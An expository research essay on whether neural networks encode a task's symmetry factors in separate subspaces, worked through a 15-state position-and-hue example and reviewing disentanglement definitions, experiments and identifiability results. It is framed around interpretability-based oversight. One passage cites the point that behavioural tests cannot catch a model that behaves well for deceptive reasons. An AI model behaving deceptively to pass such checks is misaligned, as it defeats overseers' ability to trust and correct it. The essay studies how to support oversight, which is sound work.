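# Do neural networks factor tasks along their true symmetries, and can oversight rely on it?

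## What would it mean for a network to find a task's symmetry factors?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Many tasks have symmetries, meaning changes to the input that leave the correct answer unchanged or change it in a predictable way. Moving a cat to the left of a photograph doesn't change the correct label, and adding one to either number in a sum raises the answer by one. Symmetries often split into independent parts, such as moving an object and recolouring it. Several fields investigate whether trained networks encode such parts separately, including the theory of training and mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. Asking this question precisely requires some vocabulary from group theory, the branch of mathematics that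 deals with symmetry.

### A picture with fifteen states

Suppose a picture shows a single shape that can be in any of five positions and any of three hues. Both properties are cyclic. A step right from the last position returns the shape to the first, and the hue changes from red to green to blue and back to red. If we number the positions 0 to 4 and the hues 0 to 2, each of the picture's 15 states is a pair (p, h). This is a smaller version of the grid world that Higgins, Amos and colleagues used in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018), where an object moves along two axes, changes colour and reappears on the opposite side when it crosses an edge.

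A *group* is a set of reversible transformations that one can carry out one after another, always arriving at a transformation that is also in the set. It contains the transformation that does nothing, and for every member another that undoes it. The five shifts of position form the cyclic group Z₅, the numbers 0 to 4 with addition modulo 5, so that 3 + 4 gives 2. The three shifts of hue form Z₃ in the same way. A *group action* is the rule for what each transformation does to each state. Here a shift by a positions and b hues acts as

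(a, b) · (p, h) = (p + a mod 5, h + b mod 3).

The pairs (a, b) combine entry by entry and form a group of 15 transformations, the *direct product* Z₅ × Z₃, whose *product factors* are Z₅ and Z₃. Moving the shape never changes its hue, recolouring never moves it, and the two can be done in either order with the same result. By contrast, the group of all rotations of a solid object is not a direct product of rotations about x, y and z, because the result of rotating about different axes generally depends on the order.

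The same group can also be described without visible factors. Because 5 and 3 have no common divisor greater than 1, each number from 0 to 14 is determined by its remainders on division by 5 and by 3. This is the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents as a way to break one calculation into smaller independent ones. Position 1 with hue 2 becomes state 11, which leaves remainders 1 and 2, and the 15 states become the hours on a 15-hour dial. One step in position with the hue fixed moves the hand forward six hours, and one step in hue with the position fixed moves it forward ten. Z₅ × Z₃ and Z₁₅ are therefore two names for the same group, which He, Wang and colleagues use as a running example in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026).

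A function of the picture is *invariant* under a transformation if its output stays the same, and *equivariant* if its output changes in a matching way:

f(g · s) = g · f(s) for every state s and every transformation g,

where the g on the right acts on outputs. The function that names the hue is invariant under Z₅, since moving the shape does not affect the answer, and equivariant under Z₃, since one step in hue moves the answer one step.

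### From transformations to frequencies

Networks compute with lists of numbers, so comparing a network with a group requires expressing the group in linear algebra. A *group representation* assigns a matrix to each group element so that composing two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For Z₅, we can place the five positions at the corners of a regular pentagon and represent a shift by *a* positions as a rotation of the plane by 72*a* degrees. Two shifts in a row add their angles, and five single steps lead back to the start. Rotating by 144 degrees per step works equally well but visits the corners in a different order. The 72-degree version has frequency 1, and the 144-degree version has frequency 2.

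An *irreducible component*, or irrep, is a group representation that does not split into smaller ones. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, describe irreps as the building blocks of all other group representations. For a cyclic group each irrep is a Fourier frequency. For groups in which the order of operations matters, some irreps are larger matrices. In Z₅ × Z₃ every irrep has a pair of frequencies, k for position and l for hue, and multiplies by the complex number

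exp(2πi (ka/5 + lb/3)), with k from 0 to 4 and l from 0 to 2.

That makes 15 irreps. An irrep is *pure* if only one product factor acts on it and *mixed* if both do. A network's weights are usually real numbers, so each frequency pair (k, l) appears with its negative (−k, −l), and the two share a plane that the group rotates.

| Irreps of Z₅ × Z₃ | Frequencies | Number | In real coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
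| Constant | k = 0, l = 0 | 1 | one line, on which nothing acts |
| Pure, position | k ≠ 0, l = 0 | 4 | two planes |
| Pure, hue | k = 0, l ≠ 0 | 2 | one plane |
| Mixed | k ≠ 0, l ≠ 0 | 8 | four planes |

The dial with fifteen hours is one of the mixed planes, with frequencies k = 2 and l = 2. A step in position turns it by 144 degrees, or six hours, and a step in hue turns it by 240 degrees, or ten hours.

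### Internal representations, features and probes

A picture enters a network as a list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of parameters, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the result. The numbers at a given layer are its activations. Together, a layer's activations for one input form its *internal representation* of that input, which is a point in a space with one dimension for each activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, defines a *feature* as a geometric structure in this space that both predicts the presence of a concept and causally influences behaviour related to it.

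In the simplest case, the structure is a direction, and the projection of the activations onto it measures how strongly the concept is present. A line would separate the last value of a cyclic variable from the first, so the variable needs a subspace, which *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) defines as the span of a set of basis vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Lee, Canby and colleagues, lists days of the week among the concepts for which researchers have reported circular representations.

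Three possible codes for the 15 states show what is at stake.

- The *two-plane code* uses four numbers: the cosine and sine of 72p degrees, then the cosine and sine of 120h degrees. Position rotates the first plane and hue the second. A code like this is *disentangled*: each product factor changes its own subspace and leaves the other alone.
- The *dial code* uses two numbers, the coordinates of the state's hour on the dial. Both product factors rotate the same plane, so the code is *entangled*.
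- The *lookup table* uses 15 units, one for each state, with the matching unit at 1 and the rest at 0.

All three map each state to a distinct point, so they lose no information, but they differ in what an outsider can do with them.

Researchers usually read a variable out of a network with a *linear probe*. They freeze the network, collect activations h for inputs with known labels, and fit a prediction of the form g(Wh + b). Only W and b are trained, and g turns scores into probabilities when the labels are categories. A probe for hue succeeds completely on the two-plane code, because the three hues sit at the corners of a triangle. It fails on the dial, where hue 0 occupies hours 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, a regular pentagon around the centre, and the other hues occupy the same pentagon turned by a few hours. No straight line separates them, and the best-fitting probe gives every hue a probability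 of one third for every state.

The probe also succeeds on the lookup table, by adding up the five units that belong to each hue. But nothing in the table sets hue apart, because the activations vary equally in 14 dimensions across the 15 states. Hue accounts for two of these dimensions, position for four and mixed components for eight. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) cautions more generally that a sufficiently rich set of features, even a random one, allows a linear readout of almost any smooth variable.

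Changing a variable requires more of a code than reading it does. One common method, *steering*, adds a fixed vector to the activations, often the difference between the average activations for two values. Suppose we want to change hue 0 to hue 1. In the two-plane code, adding the difference vector does exactly this at every position. On the dial, both averages lie at the centre, so the vector is zero and steering has no effect. In the lookup table, the vector lowers five units by 0.2 and raises five others by 0.2. The probe then outputs hue 1, but the unit for the old picture is still the most active, at 0.8, so a later layer that picks the most active unit would still pick the old picture.

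### What training specifies

Suppose a network receives a state and a shift and must name the resulting state. It produces 15 scores, one for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The *cross-entropy loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 2.7 when all 15 states get equal probability, and it approaches zero as the right answer's probability approaches one. Training starts from random parameters. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, describes stochastic gradient descent as one of the most effective approaches to training. Each step takes a small batch of examples, computes how the average loss would change with each parameter, and moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that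 lowers it.

The loss depends only on the scores and the right answer, not on how the network arranges the states internally. With suitable later layers, the two-plane code, the dial and the lookup table can all support perfect answers. If training reliably produces one of them, the cause must lie in the architecture, the initial weights, the path of gradient descent or the data.

### Three meanings of "factor"

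Researchers use "factor" to mean product factors, irreducible components or independent hidden causes. These differ on the 15 states, and a network can separate one kind while mixing another.

Z₅ × Z₃ has two product factors and 15 irreducible components (irreps). The position factor has two planes, and since either one distinguishes all five positions, a network can discard the other and still represent the shape's position. The mixed components belong to neither product factor. A network could therefore devote every unit to a single irrep and still have no unit or plane that represents hue alone. The dial code is the extreme case, since it consists of one irrep and its mirror image and isolates no property that a person would recognize in the picture.

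Whether hidden causes are independent depends on their probability distribution. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) describes the usual setting, in which hidden variables, the "factors of variation", are drawn at random and a further process turns them into an observation. Position and hue are independent in this sense if knowing one gives no information about the other. They are not independent in a collection where most shapes on the left are red, but the group and its product factors are unchanged, because one can still move and recolour any shape.

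Factors can also be statistically independent without matching the symmetries. If all 15 pictures are equally common, then row and column are independent in any arrangement of the pictures in a table of five rows and three columns. There are about 1.8 billion such arrangements, not counting the order of rows and columns. But the symmetry group has only one subgroup with five elements and only one with three, so it splits only into position and hue. (Groups with repeated sizes, such as five positions and five hues, do allow splits that mix the two.) *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) objects that most methods for finding factors without labels look for statistically independent factors and treat them as the true ones.

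Hidden causes need not have any symmetry. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) considers several random processes that run in parallel, each with its own hidden state. The network receives each combination of their outputs as a single symbol, with no sign that the symbol has parts. The processes are *conditionally independent* if, given the observed symbol, the hidden state of each evolves independently of the others. A network that predicts such a sequence has to track how likely each hidden state is, and it can do this for all the processes jointly or for each one separately. If position and hue were two such processes, with five and three hidden states, a joint code would need 14 numbers, because there are 15 combinations and their probabilities sum to one. A factored code would need six, four for position and two for hue.

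A factored network would help an overseer, meaning a person or body responsible for checking what a model does. Barez and colleagues point out that good results on a finite set of tests do not establish which mechanism produced them, and that measures based on behaviour alone are not robust against a model that behaves well for deceptive reasons. If a model kept the variables that people use in separate subspaces, an overseer could read one of them, check whether a decision depends on it, and correct it without disturbing the rest. For example, an overseer may want to check that a network sorts shapes by position and ignores their hue. In the two-plane code, the overseer can erase the hue plane and see whether any answer changes, but on the dial, erasing the plane that carries hue also erases position.

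## What does the group-theoretic definition of disentanglement require?

Erasing hue without changing position requires hue to have its own subspace, and researchers have disagreed about what that means. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) describes the existing definitions as mixed up with one another and examines when one implies another. Higgins and colleagues proposed a definition in 2018 based on transformations instead of statistics, in which the factors to be disentangled are the factors of a direct product of groups.

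### The three conditions

The definition involves a set W of world states, a process that turns each state into an observation (such as a program that draws the picture), and a network that turns the observation into a point in a space Z. Chaining the two gives a map f from states to internal representations. A group G = G₁ × … × Gₙ acts on the states. The map f is disentangled with respect to this product if three conditions hold:

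1. G also acts on Z.
2. f is equivariant, so f(g · w) = g · f(w) for every transformation g and state w.
3. Z splits into subspaces Z₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Zₙ such that each Gᵢ changes only Zᵢ and leaves the others alone.

The sign ⊕ means that every vector in Z can be written in exactly one way as a sum of one vector from each subspace. A subspace can have several dimensions and need not line up with individual units of the network. Many earlier methods and scores assumed one unit per factor.

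If every state has its own point in Z, the first two conditions hold automatically on those points, because we can define the effect of g on f(w) to be f(g · w). Only the third condition is then difficult to satisfy. The first two can fail when two states look the same, for instance because one object hides another, since a transformation may then send one point to two different places.

With position and hue, the third condition has a simple consequence. Recolouring the shape cannot affect Z₁, so the part of the code in Z₁ depends only on the position p. In the same way, the part in Z₂ depends only on the hue h. Therefore

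f(p, h) = u(p) + v(h),

and the vector that leads from one position to another is the same at every hue. This is why steering with a fixed vector works on a disentangled code.

The conditions do not require the code to contain any information. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) proved in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* that a network sending every state to the same point satisfies the conditions for every group. Anyone who applies the definition has to check separately that the states remain distinguishable.

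### Two circles and one circle

The two-plane code for the 15 states satisfies all three conditions:

f(p, h) = (cos 72p°, sin 72p°, cos 120h°, sin 120h°).

A shift by a positions and b hues rotates the first plane by 72a degrees and the second by 120b degrees. These rotations combine in the same way as the shifts, and five steps in position or three in hue make a full turn, so G acts on Z. Shifting the picture and then encoding it gives the angles 72(p + a) and 120(h + b), and so does encoding it and then rotating. Position shifts rotate only the first plane, and hue shifts rotate only the second. Higgins and colleagues give the same construction for their grid world, with one circle each for horizontal position, vertical position and colour.

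The dial code puts both properties on one circle. With steps half as large as before, the angle is

θ = 72p + 120h degrees.

One step in position moves the hand of a 15-hour clock three hours, and one step in hue moves it five. The 15 states all land on different hours, so the code is lossless. It is also equivariant, because shifting position by a steps and hue by b steps rotates the circle by 72a + 120b degrees.

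But the third condition fails, because both factors rotate the same circle. No choice of axes avoids this. If the plane split into a line for position and a line for hue, the five states with the same hue would have the same coordinate on the hue line, and so would lie on one straight line. They can't, because all five are on the circle, and a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. So a network can respect a symmetry exactly, with a counterpart for every transformation, and still not separate the symmetry's factors.

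The lookup table, with one unit per state, fails too. Moving the shape from position 0 to position 1 switches one pair of units when the shape is red and a different pair when it is green, so no single vector represents the move. Both representations fail because of their geometry, not because they lack information. If Z were just a set of 15 labels, we could rename each hour of the dial as a pair (p, h) and satisfy the third condition.

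### The linear version

Higgins and colleagues also give a stricter definition, in which every transformation acts on Z as a matrix. Z then carries a group representation, and this has to split into one block for each product factor:

ρ(g₁, g₂) = ρ₁(g₁) ⊕ ρ₂(g₂).

The linear definition therefore allows the constant and the pure components but excludes the mixed ones, which account for eight of the 15 dimensions available to our picture. Whether gradient training avoids mixed components is an empirical question. *Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* (2025) generalizes the idea with the isotypic decomposition, which groups all copies of the same irreducible component into one subspace.

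A code made of just the two numbers p and h is disentangled but not linearly disentangled. Most steps to the right add one to p, but the step from the last position to the first subtracts four, and no single matrix does both. Higgins and colleagues found a code of this kind when they trained CCI-VAE, a variant of the variational autoencoder (VAE), on their grid world. A VAE learns to compress each picture into a few noisy numbers and rebuild the picture from them, with a penalty that keeps the numbers close to a standard distribution. CCI-VAE gave horizontal position, vertical position and colour an axis each, but it laid each cycle out along a straight line, so its two ends no longer met.

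The linear version also needs more dimensions. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues argue that two dimensions cannot hold two cyclic variables. Each variable would have only a line, on which a linear step multiplies by some real number a. If the variable has five positions, five steps lead back to the start, so a⁵ = 1. Then a = 1, and every position is at the same point on the line. With an even number of positions, a = −1 also works, a case their proof overlooks, but it separates only odd positions from even ones. Each cycle of three or more values therefore needs a plane, so two such cycles need four dimensions.

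### Which factors?

The definition takes the decomposition of G as given, but a group can have several. Suppose a shape is either left or right and either red or green. The group is Z₂ × Z₂, with four elements: do nothing, move, recolour, and do both. Any two of the last three generate the whole group, so it can be split in three ways. One split pairs "recolour" with "move", and another pairs "move" with "move and recolour". Suppose a network stores colour on one axis and, on another, whether the shape is either red-left or green-right. Its representation is disentangled with respect to the second split but entangled with respect to the first, because recolouring changes both axes.

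The number of splits grows quickly. A five-by-five grid has the group Z₅ × Z₅, which contains six subgroups of five elements. Any two of these subgroups form a split, so there are fifteen splits. Higgins and colleagues call the split into position and colour *natural* and accept that the abstract group does not single it out. They expect an agent to find it by acting on the world. For example, gravity distinguishes vertical movement from horizontal.

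Splits can also be coarser or finer. For example, position can count as one factor or two, depending on what later tasks need. Higgins and colleagues suggest that a cycle of four positions might split further, but it can't, because a split would need two different subgroups with two elements each and Z₄ has only one. A cycle of six positions does split, into Z₂ × Z₃.

Some intuitive factors are not factors in a direct product, which the definition requires. The group of 3D rotations, SO(3), is not a direct product of rotations about the x, y and z axes, so no network can disentangle those three rotations from one another. SO(3) as a whole can still be one factor alongside colour.

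### Still pictures and actions

Even with the right decomposition, a collection of pictures does not determine what the transformations do, as Caselles-Dupré and colleagues proved. For example, one world may cycle through its hues from red to green to blue, and another from red to blue to green. Both produce the same pictures and have the same group, but the rotation that matches one step of hue in the first world turns the wrong way in the second. Our 15 pictures allow two cyclic orders for the hues and 24 for the positions, so 48 different worlds could have produced them. To tell these worlds apart, a learner needs transitions, each consisting of a picture, an action and the next picture. The impossibility theorem for unsupervised disentanglement is a separate result about statistically independent hidden causes.

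Real pictures do contain hints, since a ball in one position overlaps with the same ball one step away. *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments* (Quessard, Barrett and Clements, 2020) tested how much depends on such hints, using a ball on a 10 × 10 grid that wraps around at the edges. From pixels alone, two kinds of VAE arranged the positions in a grid but missed the wrap-around. When the pixels were replaced with one input unit per position, which removes all overlap, neither VAE found any structure. A method that also received the actions recovered the full structure from both kinds of input.

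### Learning the split from actions

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues built a network, Forward-VAE, for pictures of a disc that moves left, right, up and down on a plane with the same wrap-around. The network encodes each picture as four numbers and assigns a 4 × 4 matrix to each action. Besides the usual VAE loss, training penalizes the squared difference between the next picture's code and the code that the action's matrix predicts. The learned matrices matched the ideal rotations with a mean squared difference on the order of 10⁻⁴.

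This success depended heavily on the design. The researchers let training adjust only one 2 × 2 block in each matrix, the first for horizontal moves and the second for vertical ones, which fixed in advance the plane for each factor. When they made every entry trainable, the network still learned a linear and equivariant code, but it mixed the two coordinates. So a network can respect a symmetry without separating its factors in practice as well as in theory.

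Quessard and colleagues replaced the fixed blocks with a penalty. Their matrices are products of rotations, one for each pair of dimensions, so in four dimensions each action has six angles to learn. The network encodes a picture, applies the matrices of the next few actions, and tries to reconstruct the pictures that followed. The penalty adds up the squares of all the angles for an action except the largest:

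L = Σₐ Σ |θᵃᵢⱼ|², leaving out the largest angle of each action a.

On the 10 × 10 grid this quantity was 0.32 without the penalty and 0.00012 with it. With the penalty, vertical moves rotated one plane by 36 degrees and horizontal moves rotated the plane at right angles to it. The team also showed the network a teapot that turned by 72 degrees about any of three axes in front of a background with five colours. From a single sequence of 1,000 random actions, and without any information about which actions belonged together, the network learned to use three dimensions for all the rotations and two others for colour. This is the split into SO(3) and colour that the definition permits.

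The penalty, however, measures how many planes each action uses, not whether two actions share a plane. On the 15 states, the one-circle code gives each action a single angle, so its penalty is zero even though the code is entangled. The 10 × 10 grid has no one-circle code, because its 100 positions cannot be placed on one circle so that every move is a rotation. The penalty also depends on which actions are available. If the only action moved and recoloured the shape at once, training would favour the entangled one-circle code, because its penalty would still be zero while the two-circle code would have a penalty of about 1.6 for the 72-degree turn.

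Separation brought modest practical benefits in these small worlds. Quessard and colleagues found that the penalty made multi-step predictions more accurate over 20 training runs on a 5 × 5 grid. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the action connecting two encoded pictures. Disentangled codes helped when data or classifier size was limited, but with enough of both, classifiers could reach 100% accuracy with any of the codes.

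### Measuring the result

In *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022) turned the linear definition into a score. If a code is linearly disentangled and every picture is a transformed copy of one base picture, then undoing each picture's transformation inside the network should bring all the codes to a single point. The score, which is zero in the perfect case, is the codes' average squared distance from their mean after the transformations are undone, using the linearly disentangled group representation that minimizes it.

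In practice they treat one factor at a time. They subtract from each code its average over that factor, keep the two dimensions with the most remaining variation, and try rotations at frequencies from −10 to 10. They then average the best results across the factors. With ordinary distances and circles of radius 1, the two-circle code scores 0. The one-circle code scores 1, because undoing the rotation for position still leaves the points spread around the circle by hue.

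The team tested several methods on three sets of pictures, showing a moving square, a turning arrow and an airplane. Each set has two cyclic factors with 64 values each, which makes 4,096 pictures. The team's method, LSBD-VAE, gives the network a latent space made of two circles. For pairs of pictures related by a known transformation, it also adds a form of the score to the training loss.

| Method | Square | Arrow | Airplane |
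|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 0.634 | 1.316 | 1.342 |
| Quessard and colleagues | 1.686 | 1.183 | 0.558 |
| LSBD-VAE, no labelled pairs | 0.749 | 1.627 | 1.165 |
| LSBD-VAE, 256 labelled pairs | 0.104 | 1.475 | 0.153 |
| LSBD-VAE, 768 labelled pairs | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.180 |
| LSBD-VAE, sequences of actions | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.185 |

The scores are means over ten runs, and lower is better. A space of the right shape did not help much without labels, but labels covering between an eighth and three eighths of the pictures were enough for good scores. Older measures did not capture this difference. On the arrow pictures, the standard VAE got a perfect score on one common disentanglement measure, despite its 1.316 here. Some methods were also fragile. Tonnaer and colleagues reproduced Forward-VAE's success on its original world, with a score of 0.012, but got no reasonable results from it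 on their own pictures.

LSBD-VAE requires the group, its decomposition and a suitable group representation in advance, and it trains directly on the quantity the score measures. Its low scores therefore show that a network can learn a disentangled code, but they don't show that ordinary training produces one.

Much recent work still specifies the split by hand. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) penalizes any change in coordinates listed in advance as unaffected by an action. *MIRROR* (2026), which looks for symmetries in recorded robot interactions, uses fixed group representations that divide the code into rotating and invariant coordinates. *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025) instead learns which parts of the code a transformation affects.

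Other researchers question the assumption that transformations form a group. Every transformation in a group must be reversible, but eating an item in a game cannot be undone. An obstacle on the plane blocks some moves near it but leaves the rest of the symmetry intact. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (Dean, Alonso and Mondragón, 2023) extends equivariance and disentanglement to transformations that do not form a group. *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries* (Opperman, Alonso and Mondragón, 2026) uses groupoids, in which reversible transformations may apply to some states and not to others. Its agent learned faster than a standard one in large environments with many partial symmetries.

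### The obstacle for continuous encoders

Neural networks usually compute continuous functions, so a tiny change in the input cannot make the output jump. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021) argue in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators* that this conflicts with disentanglement. For example, most images made of three pixels in a row have three distinct versions under cyclic shifts. The subspace for position therefore needs three points, which must be the same for every image if the subspace is to encode only position. An all-black image has only one version, but a continuous network would have to map it to all three points, because nearly black images can be at any of them.

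Nearly symmetric images also cause trouble. Rotating an equilateral triangle by 120 degrees gives the same triangle. If one corner has a tiny dent, the rotated image is nearly identical to the original, yet the encoder has to place the two far apart. Bouchacourt and colleagues generalized this argument, proving that no continuous encoder can disentangle a finite group acting on the space of all images. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) establishes a related limit for methods that first turn every input to a standard pose, and demonstrates such a discontinuity in a published code library. In *SIEVE* (2026), Lee, Park and Choi prove that a topological obstacle also arises when equivariant networks learn to reconstruct 3D shapes from points masked with a constant.

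The theorem of Bouchacourt and colleagues assumes more than the three conditions of the 2018 definition. It requires one subspace to hold only the pose and another to hold everything that the transformation leaves unchanged, such as the object's identity. Identity in this sense is a hidden cause with no group of its own, and it is not part of the three conditions. Those conditions would allow an encoder to put the black image at the centre of the position plane, where rotation has no effect, although the plane would then also reveal something about what the image shows. The theorem also covers all possible images, while a network receives only some. Our 15 pictures pose no problem, because every nonzero shift changes each of them.

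The experiments nonetheless suggest that the difficulty is real. Bouchacourt and colleagues trained three kinds of VAE on handwritten digits in ten orientations. When the training data contained only the digit 4, one dimension of the code captured most of the rotation. With all ten digits, rotation affected many dimensions, and no small subspace contained it. Giving the network the angle and confining rotation to one plane did not solve the problem. On a set of 2,000 simple shapes, this network often replaced the input with a different, stereotyped shape. The researchers concede that a larger model with more training might do better.

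They instead propose *distributed operators*, which may change the entire code. Their shift operator divides the code into blocks with one number for each step of the cycle, and a transformation shifts the numbers within each block. A linear encoder with this operator learned to rotate simple shapes, but the same encoder failed when rotation was confined to one plane of the code. Stacked operators handled a group of 25 translations, and translations combined with four rotations, where the order of the transformations affects the result. The method still requires pairs of transformed pictures and the length of each cycle. *Geometric Priors for Generalizable World Models via Vector Symbolic Architecture* (2026) takes a similar approach, encoding a state as a list of points on circles and an action as a turn of each circle.

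Bouchacourt and colleagues therefore redefine a disentangled model as an equivariant one that has a separate operator for each factor, no matter which part of the representation that operator acts on. By this standard the one-circle code is disentangled, since a turn of 72 degrees moves the shape and a turn of 120 degrees recolours it. Someone who knows the operators can change the hue without changing the position. But a linear probe still cannot read the hue, and erasing the plane that holds the hue also erases the position.

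## Can data alone determine which factors are the true ones?

The methods that separated factors in small worlds all used information beyond the pictures, such as a record of actions, labelled pairs or a split fixed in advance. Many researchers had hoped to separate factors from pictures alone, by training networks to encode the pictures in statistically independent coordinates. They sought independent hidden causes, not the product factors of a group. *Identifiability* is the question of whether the data and the training objective determine those causes, and up to what ambiguity. It is the central question of independent component analysis (ICA), the study of recovering independent signals from mixtures of them.

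### Two sets of causes for the same pictures

Suppose two hidden causes, z₁ and z₂, are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², the new pair has the same density as the old one, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent and normal. If one program draws a picture from z, a second program can start from u, convert it to z and draw the same picture. Both programs produce each picture equally often, so more pictures cannot show which program made the data. A code with z₁ on one axis and z₂ on the other matches the causes in the first program, but in the second program, changing either cause changes the values on both axes.

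*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues) proves that the same problem affects any two or more independent causes with a continuous distribution. The proof converts each cause to a uniform variable, by replacing each value with the probability of a smaller one, and then to a normal variable. It multiplies the result by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries, then reverses the two conversions. The new variables have the same distribution as the originals, but each depends on all the originals. There are infinitely many such matrices. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) points out that even unlimited data would not remove the ambiguity, although structure in real data and networks may favour one solution.

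A linear probe can undo a 45-degree rotation. But suppose we rotate each point by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. This also preserves the normal density, and it bends straight lines into spirals, so no linear probe recovers z₁ exactly.

The problem is much smaller if the pictures are a linear function of the causes and the causes are not normally distributed. Two independent uniform variables fill a square. Turning the square by 45 degrees makes a diamond. In the new coordinates, u₂ must be zero whenever u₁ is at its maximum, so u₁ and u₂ are not independent. The corners therefore reveal the original axes. A nonlinear function can bend the diamond back into a square and remove this clue.

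### The experiments of 2018 to 2020

The same team trained more than 12,000 networks to compare six variants of the VAE, most of which add a penalty meant to make the coordinates of the code independent. They trained each variant at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds, on each of seven collections of simple pictures. On average, the choice of variant explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, so a run with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting.

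The team also found no way to identify the good runs without labels. Settings that scored best on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice on another only 59.3% of the time. The penalties made the noisy coordinates used during training less correlated, but for most variants the average coordinates, which researchers use as the code, became more correlated as the penalty grew.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the study to more than 14,000 networks and found that measures of disentanglement gave systematically different results. All the networks were small by present standards and had ten-dimensional codes. The results are strong evidence that independence was a weak guide to the true factors for this family of methods, but they don't cover networks that learn from labels or sequences.

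### Extra information and two degrees of recovery

Changes in variance over time can distinguish the original causes from the rotated pair. Suppose both causes have variance 1 in one period, and the variance of z₁ rises to 4 in the next. The rotated pair is independent in the first period, but its covariance in the second is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. Up to reordering and rescaling, the original causes are the only linear mixes that are independent in both periods.

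*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods that exploit such changes. Time-contrastive learning, for example, trains a network to identify which segment of a recording an observation came from. Depending on how the distributions vary, the best possible network recovers the causes up to a linear mix or up to a separate distortion of each.

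The difference between a linear mix and a unit for each cause matters to anyone inspecting a network. If h is the internal representation and z the list of causes, recovery up to a linear mix means

h = Az, with A an invertible matrix,

while recovery up to reordering and rescaling means that each row and column of A has just one nonzero entry, so that each unit carries one cause. Take h₁ = z₁ + z₂ and h₂ = z₂ − z₁. Each cause moves this code along its own line, so the code is disentangled by the group-theoretic definition even though both units mix the causes. An inspector with labels for z₁ can find the readout (h₁ − h₂)/2. Without labels, and with normally distributed causes, nothing distinguishes the two true lines from any other pair at right angles.

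### What classification recovers

Class labels can be enough to recover the hidden causes up to a linear mix, even when the labels don't name those causes. Reizinger and colleagues proved this for a specific model of the data. Each class c has a unit vector v_c, and the hidden causes z of its examples lie on a sphere, clustered around v_c with density proportional to exp(κ⟨v_c, z⟩), where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and a larger κ means a tighter cluster. A continuous one-to-one function then turns z into a picture. The proof also requires enough class vectors, pointing in sufficiently varied directions, and a network that reaches the global minimum of the cross-entropy loss.

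The proof compares odds. If all classes are equally common, then for any two classes c and c′

ln [p(c | z) / p(c′ | z)] = κ⟨v_c − v_c′, z⟩.

A network with a linear final layer computes the corresponding quantity as β⟨w_c − w_c′, h(z)⟩, where w_c is the final layer's weight vector for class c and β is a scale. Cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when the network outputs the true probabilities, so at the minimum the two expressions must agree for every pair of classes. Because the network's expression is linear in h and the other is linear in z, the equations determine h as a linear function of z when there are enough classes.

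The researchers tested the idea on pictures by training networks to name an object's category and then fitting linear readouts for other properties. In simple 3D scenes, the correlation between true and predicted object size rose from 0.21 with raw pixels to 0.99 with a convolutional network's activations. In photographs of a robot arm, the correlation for vertical position rose from 0.44 to 0.71. They excluded periodic variables such as orientation, which do not fit their data model, so these results have little bearing on cyclic factors like those in our 15 pictures.

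They also examined two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Linear classifiers predicted most human annotations of the photographs better than chance, but they could also predict some, such as unusual brightness, from raw pixels or untrained networks. This evidence is weaker because the annotations are probably not the true causes, and Kutluozen and colleagues' caution about linear probes also applies here.

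### How many dimensions the layer has

In *Complete or Sparse* (2026), Zhou and Klindt prove four theorems about layers that have fewer units than the data have hidden causes. They write n for the number of causes and m for the number of units. They assume that the label probabilities are softmax(W\*z), where z is the vector of causes and W\* is a fixed matrix. Subtracting the average row of W\* from every row gives a matrix whose rank, n′, is the number of independent combinations of causes that affect the labels. For example, if there are two causes and the labels depend only on z₁ + z₂, then n = 2 and n′ = 1.

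| Conditions | Code at the global minimum |
|---|---|
| m ≥ n′ | Linear in the causes, apart from components that the classifier ignores |
| m < n′, with causes spread over a solid region | Generally nonlinear |
| m = n = n′, non-negative causes and activations, lowest energy | One cause per unit |
| m ≥ n′, at most k causes active at once, spark above 2k | A linear mix from which sparse methods can recover every cause |

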